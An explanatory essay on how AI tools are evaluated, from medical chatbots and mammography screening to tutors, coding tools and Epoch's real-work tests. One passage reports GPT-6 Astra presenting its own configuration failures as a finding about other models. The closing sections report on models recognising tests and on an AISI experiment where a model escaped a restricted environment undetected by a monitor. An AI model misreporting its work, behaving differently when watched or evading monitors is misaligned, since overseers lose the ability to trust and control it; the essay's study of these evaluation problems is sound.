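An endoscopist only has to look where the software draws a box on the screen. A person who asks a chatbot about symptoms has to describe them, understand the reply and decide what to do, so there are more steps at which an accurate chatbot can fail to help.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led team (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what condition the patient might have and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other method, such as a search engine.

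The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with about 47% in the control group. Participants with a model were also no better than the control group at choosing where to seek care. On that question, the models alone were correct in only 56.3% of cases, so many people would have received the wrong advice even if they and the models had communicated perfectly.

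In the conversations, participants often left out important symptoms, and models often suggested a relevant condition alongside wrong ones, leaving the participant to choose. The team also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients got better results than the real people did, so testing the chatbots only on them would have overestimated how well the chatbots worked for real people.

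The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better or worse than someone who has just read about it. Newer models have long since replaced all three and may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher score on complete written cases would not show that.

### Clinicians with a language model

Doctors can fail to benefit from a model even though they should be better than the public at questioning it and judging its answers. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial in which physicians made diagnoses from written cases. They scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

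Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model on actual patients. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the notes as a clinician types them and shows a green, yellow or red light. Red means that the clinician should review a possible error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes an earlier study of 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Muriuki (2025), in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*.

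*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the tool, which used GPT-4o, improved patients' outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without it. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI led to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

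Poor advice was probably not the main obstacle. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians fully followed only 20% of the advice and partly followed another 57%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28% of cases.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were still more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Fuller notes may explain part of this difference, because the experts judged the written record. AI did not clearly improve antibiotic prescribing for fever, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

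The trial had little room to show a benefit because treatment rarely failed in either group and Penda already audited its clinicians' work. Agweyu and colleagues say that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. As with MASAI's finding on interval cancers, the estimate favours AI, but the trial was too small to confirm a benefit of that size.

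### A high score on simulated patients

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has much better results than any of these, but on a different kind of test. It uses a simulated panel of experts to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to make a diagnosis (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). This is closer to a doctor's work than answering a question that already contains all the facts.

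In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study compared the system with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists.

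These scores are strong evidence that the system can reason through medical cases, including ordinary ones. But they measure accuracy on a benchmark, where the system got its facts from prepared cases and nobody's treatment depended on its answers. A lot of information can go missing when a real person supplies the facts, as it did with the Oxford participants. The hard cases also don't represent the usual range of patients, because a journal chooses them for being unusual. A system that did well on them might order too many tests for the many patients whose symptoms turn out to be minor.

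A second *Science* study tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors at several stages between arrival and admission. Using real cases removes the concern that the cases were artificial, but the hospital had already treated these patients, so the design resembles that of studies that run AI on archived mammograms.

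Microsoft next plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who see the patients independently. This would test whether the system can get the facts from a real person. Because the study would be paired, it would not show whether patients recover better when doctors use the system.

### AI tutors in schools and a university

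Students can learn nothing from an AI tutor even when its answers are correct. Three randomised trials of AI tutoring, reported in 2026, measured learning directly and had very different results.

In Sierra Leone, pupils used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in lessons led by their teachers. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile and is more than a typical year's progress. The stronger pupils gained the most.

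*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used the Khan Academy learning website with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from the website without the tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, although it was available whenever they wanted it, so the trial provides little evidence about whether it teaches well.

Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at a US university by 0.37 standard deviations. The trial compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors. A drop of that size would move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Grades may have fallen because students let the tutor do work they would have learned from, but lower grades alone cannot confirm this.

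The trials differ in the product, the students' age and the measure of learning, so they cannot show which difference mattered most. Teachers in Sierra Leone made sure that pupils used the tutor, which is a plausible explanation for the success there. Google was studying its own product, which is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the trial.

### Experienced software developers

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, expected to measure how much AI speeds up skilled programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the team randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. When allowed AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude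 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. A survey of the developers would therefore have been wrong about even the direction of the effect.

METR also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone on 18 tasks from similar projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the code that METR checked by hand was ready to use without more work. Automatic tests don't check whether code is well documented or easy to maintain. A developer has to find and fix such problems, and benchmark scores don't measure the time this takes.

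The 2025 result is now out of date. In February 2026, METR published new estimates from work done with later tools. Developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR concluded that even these estimates of the time saved were probably too low and that it needed a different study design. Some developers refused to join the study because they did not want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. Early adoption of computer-aided detection created a similar obstacle in American mammography. The models have improved so much since February that neither set of results describes the tools developers use in December 2026.

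### When use goes better than the tests suggest

A list of disappointing trials can make failure look like the normal result, because people remember and repeat the surprising ones. For example, the trial in which GPT-4 hardly helped physicians with diagnosis is misleading when cited alone. Much of the same team ran a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), about choosing treatments and next steps, and physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it.

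Some systems also stay accurate when they are tested on new patients rather than archived images. Sánchez describes a prospective trial of software that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, with no specialist reviewing its decision. Among 900 people with diabetes, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, meeting the targets set in advance. The trial measured accuracy rather than whether patients' sight was saved, but the software's results did not depend on a doctor accepting them.

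A standalone test can underestimate how much an AI system would help its users if it makes different mistakes from them, as the AI in the Stockholm mammography study did. Similarly, an AI tutor that is worse than a good teacher could still help pupils whose teacher has no time for them individually.

These trials can't be used to calculate how often AI tools fail, because they are not a representative sample and they set different standards for success. Researchers choose tools that are already popular or controversial, companies are more likely to publicise good results, and journalists favour both successes and reversals. The colonoscopy trials counted polyps, and would not have a result yet if they had needed to show fewer cancers. The Kenyan trial counted patients whose treatment failed, which is much harder to improve. It would look like a success if it had measured only the quality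 of the clinicians' notes.

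## What evaluation before deployment should include

A screening service that wants to use AI can run the quickest and cheapest tests first and stop if the software fails one. The mammography studies suggest testing in five stages, each of which can detect failures that the earlier ones would miss.

| Stage | Failures it can rule out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Test on consecutive local cases | The software ranks local images badly, or its threshold flags far too many women | Whether the women whom only the software flagged had cancer |
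| Silent running on live data | Images do not reach the software, or a change of equipment shifts its scores | How radiologists will respond to the results |
| Paired study | The software's extra flags are nearly all false alarms | How radiologists read without a second human reader, and the effect on interval cancers |
| Randomised comparison of whole pathways | Screening with AI finds fewer cancers, recalls many more women or leaves more interval cancers | Rare errors, and the effect of later versions |
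| Monitoring after adoption | Performance has fallen since the trial | Whether outcomes would now be better without AI |

A screening service has to do the archive test, the silent run and the monitoring itself, because the results depend on its machines and staff. It can rely on paired studies and trials done elsewhere if it plans to use the software in the same way.

### Before the software affects anyone's care

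The archive test should use every mammogram from a continuous period, so that the cases reflect the service's usual mix, and the threshold should be fixed in advance. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, an editorial by Yao and Chae (2026), describes a study in which Moshina and colleagues ran software on 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations from the Norwegian programme. The AUC was 0.93, and giving the software women's earlier images made no clear difference. In a simulation, having radiologists read only the examinations with high AI scores would have cut human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers. These results are a good reason to go on to the next stage, but they do not show what radiologists would do with the examinations they still had to read.

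A local test can quickly reveal a badly set threshold. At its original threshold in Aberdeen, Mia would have flagged about 95 of 200 consecutive mammograms, compared with 10 recalls by the service. Sensitivity takes far longer to measure. If 70 of 10,000 women had cancer and the software caught 63 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 95%. A local test can therefore catch gross failures, but it cannot distinguish a good product from a slightly better one.

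In silent running, the software scores current mammograms but nobody sees the results. The London researchers who tested Google's system this way found that they had to raise its thresholds. Silent running also tests the computer connections, which a test on archived mammograms does not. A few days of it should have exposed the IT fault in Aberdeen. Silent running poses an ethical problem because nobody acts on correct flags. A service can limit the harm by keeping the run short and having radiologists review the highest-scoring mammograms at the end.

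### Once the software affects care

A paired study has to show that recalling women whom only the software flagged finds enough cancers to justify the false alarms. A new service can compare its results with those of services in Stockholm, Aberdeen and Germany, which needed between 5 and 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

A randomised trial should compare whole screening pathways, because AI changes how work is distributed as well as who is recalled. The ISRCTN entry for EDITH, the English trial, lists outcomes that an accuracy study would leave out, including the arbitration rate, how often the software fails, how long radiologists work and in what batch sizes, why women opt out, and the cost to the health service.

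Schiaffino and colleagues want services to monitor recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates after adoption. Problems can take much longer to show up in some measures than in others. Suppose a service screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds cancer in 6 per 1,000. It would need about a year to have an 80% chance of noticing that detection had fallen by a fifth. If the share of women flagged by the software rose from 10% to 12%, the service would have the same chance of noticing within about three weeks. It therefore makes sense to track the flag rate on each machine every week and to use cancer outcomes as a slower check. Services should also count interval cancers, although the count will arrive two or three years late.

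### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

Companies can sell screening software without completing this sequence. The US FDA accepts a reader study or a standalone test. European medical device law requires manufacturers to evaluate the clinical evidence and monitor the product after sale, but not to run a randomised trial.

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a product, and a screening programme must decide whether using it would help the women screened. In the United Kingdom, the National Screening Committee advises on the second decision. *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) explains that the committee makes recommendations on major changes to screening programmes.

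The World Health Organization describes four phases of evidence for AI medical devices, from feasibility to durability. The durability phase requires continuous surveillance. Schiaffino and colleagues think that only tools in this phase deserve a strong recommendation. This standard is hard to meet because a service has to adopt a tool before anyone can monitor it in routine use.

Two reporting standards cover the clinical stages. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a checklist for small early studies in which clinicians use an AI system on actual patients. It includes items on how people used the system, what errors occurred and whether the software changed during the study. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds AI items to the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. Researchers must state the software's version, explain what happened to inputs it could not handle, and describe how its output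 was used in decisions.

These details matter in mammography because PRAIM's software changed three times during the study, and MASAI's failed to score 306 of the examinations covered in its first report. A checklist can make a report complete, but a trial can follow every item and still set a non-inferiority margin that is too generous, as ScreenTrustCAD arguably did when it allowed for detecting up to 15% fewer cancers.

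### When a quick measure can stand in for a slow one

The UK National Screening Committee wants cancer screening trials to measure deaths from cancer, because the goal of screening is to reduce them (*Experts discuss the challenges of using surrogate endpoints in cancer screening*, 2025). Such trials are large and take many years. Webb, Berg and colleagues argue in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* that the cost and the decades of waiting hold back new tests. One solution is a surrogate outcome, a quick measure that stands in for a slow one. In May 2026, the committee published a position statement in the BMJ on which surrogates the evidence supports. Blood tests that look for many cancers at once have made the question more pressing, according to LabMedica's *Position statements outline evidence standards for multi cancer detection tests*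 (2026).

Before relying on a surrogate, a measure available sooner than the final outcome, researchers need to know whether changing it changes that outcome. A correlation between the two is not enough, as the dispute over adenoma detection in colonoscopy illustrates. Researchers can check by collecting many trials and comparing each trial's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the final outcome. If trials with large effects on the surrogate also have large effects on the final outcome, a new trial's early result is a reasonable forecast of its effect on the final outcome.

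There are not yet enough studies of AI screening to establish how much a rise in detection reduces interval cancers. In MASAI, a randomised trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and there were 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or about one fewer for every seven extra detections. In the longer Danish comparison, which was not randomised, detection rose by 1.3 per 1,000 and the interval cancer rate stayed about the same.

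Researchers could use EDITH to test whether the AI products that raise detection most also reduce interval cancers most, because each of its roughly 30 centres will use a randomly chosen product. They would need to combine results from centres that use the same product. A single centre will have only about 7,300 women in each group, with perhaps 13 interval cancers per group in two years at MASAI's rate, which is far too few for a useful comparison.

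According to its ISRCTN entry, EDITH's main analysis will cover detection and recall and will take place before the interval cancers are known. The trial will also compare the cancers found at the next screen, three years later. If the health service introduces AI everywhere after a good early result, that comparison will no longer work as a test of overdiagnosis. The same could happen to MASAI in Sweden.

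Until researchers have validated the detection rate, it works best as a warning sign, which is how MASAI's team used it in the trial's first safety check. It may also be good enough to compare two versions of the same software in a pathway that a trial has already tested, if the extra cancers are of similar types. It is a poor guide when the software changes which types of cancer screening finds, as it may have done in PRAIM, where much of the increase was DCIS.

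Interval cancers are a better stand-in for deaths than the number of cancers detected, because finding harmless cancers does not reduce the number of interval cancers. But a fall in interval cancers shows only that women were diagnosed sooner, and some of them may have done equally well with a later diagnosis. The old mammography trials cannot show how closely interval cancers correspond to deaths, because women in the control groups were not screened and so had no interval cancers. Data from those trials can be used to test whether fewer advanced cancers led to fewer deaths, which is a reason to count advanced cancers in AI trials too.

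### The objection that trials are too slow

Software changes faster than trials can produce results. MASAI enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening*, and published its primary outcome in January 2026. By then, Larsen and colleagues were testing a newer version of Transpara, the software used in MASAI, on Norwegian mammograms. A sceptic can reasonably ask why a hospital should wait almost five years for evidence about a product it can no longer buy.

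Setting up a trial also takes time. The UK National Screening Committee (2023) invited researchers in May of that year to apply to lead a prospective study of AI in breast screening. According to the ISRCTN entry for the EDITH trial, first enrolment was planned for May 2026, three years later, but recruitment began that November.

If AI works, waiting to deploy it harms some women. The MASAI trial's best estimate is that 100,000 women screened without AI would have about 21 more interval cancers than the same number screened with it. But the confidence interval runs from 62 more to 32 fewer, so waiting might instead protect women. Because of this uncertainty, the argument for deploying AI quickly is strongest for people who already believe that it helps.

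A trial tests a whole screening pathway, and the software is only one part of it. MASAI tested a pathway in which most examinations had one reader and AI scores determined which had two. It is reasonable to expect a better version of the software to do at least as well in the same pathway, but an upgrade can also have unintended effects, such as changing which interval cancers get the top score.

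Accuracy studies can link the version in the trial to the version on sale by running both on the same archived mammograms and checking that the new one flags a similar share of women and at least as many cancers. This method is fast and cheap, but its results can be imprecise even in a large study. The Norwegian data covered 117,709 examinations but only 200 interval cancers. The upgrade raised 23 of these cancers to the top score and lowered 24 from it, so the true change in the share with the top score could have been anything from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 6. Researchers also cannot learn from an archive how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

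A third reply is to randomise during the rollout, so that services can measure the effect of AI while they adopt it. EDITH randomises by clinic day and includes every woman unless she opts out. After adoption, programmes could continue randomising by keeping some clinic days on the old version at each upgrade. Suppose a programme screens 200,000 women a year, finds cancer in 6 per 1,000 and keeps one clinic day in ten on the old version. After a year, it could estimate the upgrade's effect on detection to within about 20%, which is precise enough to catch a serious failure. Women on both versions would still have their mammograms read by people.

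Randomising during rollout cannot shorten the wait for interval cancers. Enrolment in MASAI took 20 months, and the last women to join then had to be followed for two years. Better planning could have shortened the next 13 months, but only a validated surrogate endpoint could replace the follow-up.

### Whether the evidence now justifies adoption

The team that ran MASAI thinks the evidence is nearly sufficient. Gommers and colleagues conclude that AI-supported screening "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice". Bertolaccini and colleagues go further, saying that the trial confirms the role of AI-supported reading in future screening. They want programmes to use AI for scheduling as well as reading mammograms.

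Schiaffino and colleagues, who wrote before the interval cancer results, judged that AI is probably beneficial and cautiously recommended it, but added that nobody knows the best way to use it. The European Commission's initiative on breast cancer suggests against having a single radiologist read examinations with AI support, yet 92% of examinations in MASAI's AI group were read this way. The Italian panel's advice on triage is much closer to what MASAI tested.

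The UK National Screening Committee has moved more slowly. An evidence review and position statement replaced its interim guidance of 2021. In 2022 the committee announced an article on how it reviews evidence about AI, and a year later it called for a prospective study. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* says that the Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues fills several of the gaps the committee had identified, and calls for more research on benefits and harms. MASAI also leaves gaps, because it covered one country and one screening round, and the effect of AI could change over time (AJMC, 2026).

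These bodies disagree mainly about what a programme should have to prove, and less about MASAI's data. A service short of radiologists gains a lot from 44% fewer readings if outcomes are no worse, a standard MASAI narrowly met. A service with enough readers has less to gain and may reasonably want evidence of better outcomes before giving up most second readings.

On the present evidence, a service with experienced radiologists and equipment like Malmö's has good grounds to adopt MASAI's pathway, ideally randomising part of the rollout. The case is much weaker for using AI to leave some examinations unread by any radiologist, or to support American radiologists who read alone. No randomised trial has reported results on interval cancers for either use.

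### What carries over to general-purpose AI

A language model that writes reports, analyses data and plans experiments needs the same basic checks as a mammography reader. The evaluation should use tasks that resemble the work people will give the model, include a comparison with people working without it, and measure more than accuracy.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has shown why realistic tasks matter. It publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into a single number, and it also tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the index, but on the staff tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. *The Epoch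 Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that an October round of the test had only 11 tasks. If Hong's November round was of similar size, a few tasks could account for much of the gap.

Two models can tie on an index and still be good at different things. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Models with similar AUCs can also differ in ways the AUC doesn't show.

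The October results also show why a partly correct answer may be of little use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Someone has to notice such a mistake before the work is useful, and a percentage score does not measure how long that takes.

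Epoch dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but it also lowers the average score, just as testing a screening AI only on subtle cancers would lower its score. The 65% is therefore not the share of Epoch's work that models can do.

Other parts of the mammography sequence are harder to copy. Cancer registries eventually record which women had cancer, but there is no comparable record of whether a research plan was the best one available. Epoch's graders apply their employer's standards, and another organisation might weigh the same faults differently. Models also change much faster than screening software. Newer versions had replaced both of October's leading models by the November test, so even a two-month trial would have been too slow.

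METR, which studied software developers in 2025, is testing a faster kind of trial. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave each person eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

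This design avoids a problem that undermined METR's earlier work, when some developers refused to work without AI. METR could also repeat the task with each new model to link the results, much as an accuracy study links two versions of Transpara. But the pilot has no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much either model helps. It also uses a single well-defined task, which is the kind of work models do best. Epoch found them weaker on open-ended tasks, and a speed-up on one program may not carry over to a whole research project.

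### Tests that a model can recognise

An image classifier gives a mammogram the same score in a trial as in a clinic, but a language model may behave differently if the situation looks like a test, as radiologists sometimes do in a reader study. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results on this in December 2026. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

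The 96% does not measure how often the suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic, which makes the model, has a measure that comes closer. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and, in 43% of them, linked signs of test awareness to a specific choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection, because a safety score is hard to interpret without that information.

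Evaluators could measure the effect of obvious signs of a test by running the same task with and without them. They could also hide test cases among ordinary requests, as Evans and colleagues did when they slipped old mammograms into radiologists' daily work. Both methods become harder as models get better at noticing small differences between a test and real use.

Monitoring after release matters more if a model behaves well only when it appears to be under test. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one experiment, models tried to escape a restricted computer environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest simulated environment, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with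 less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.
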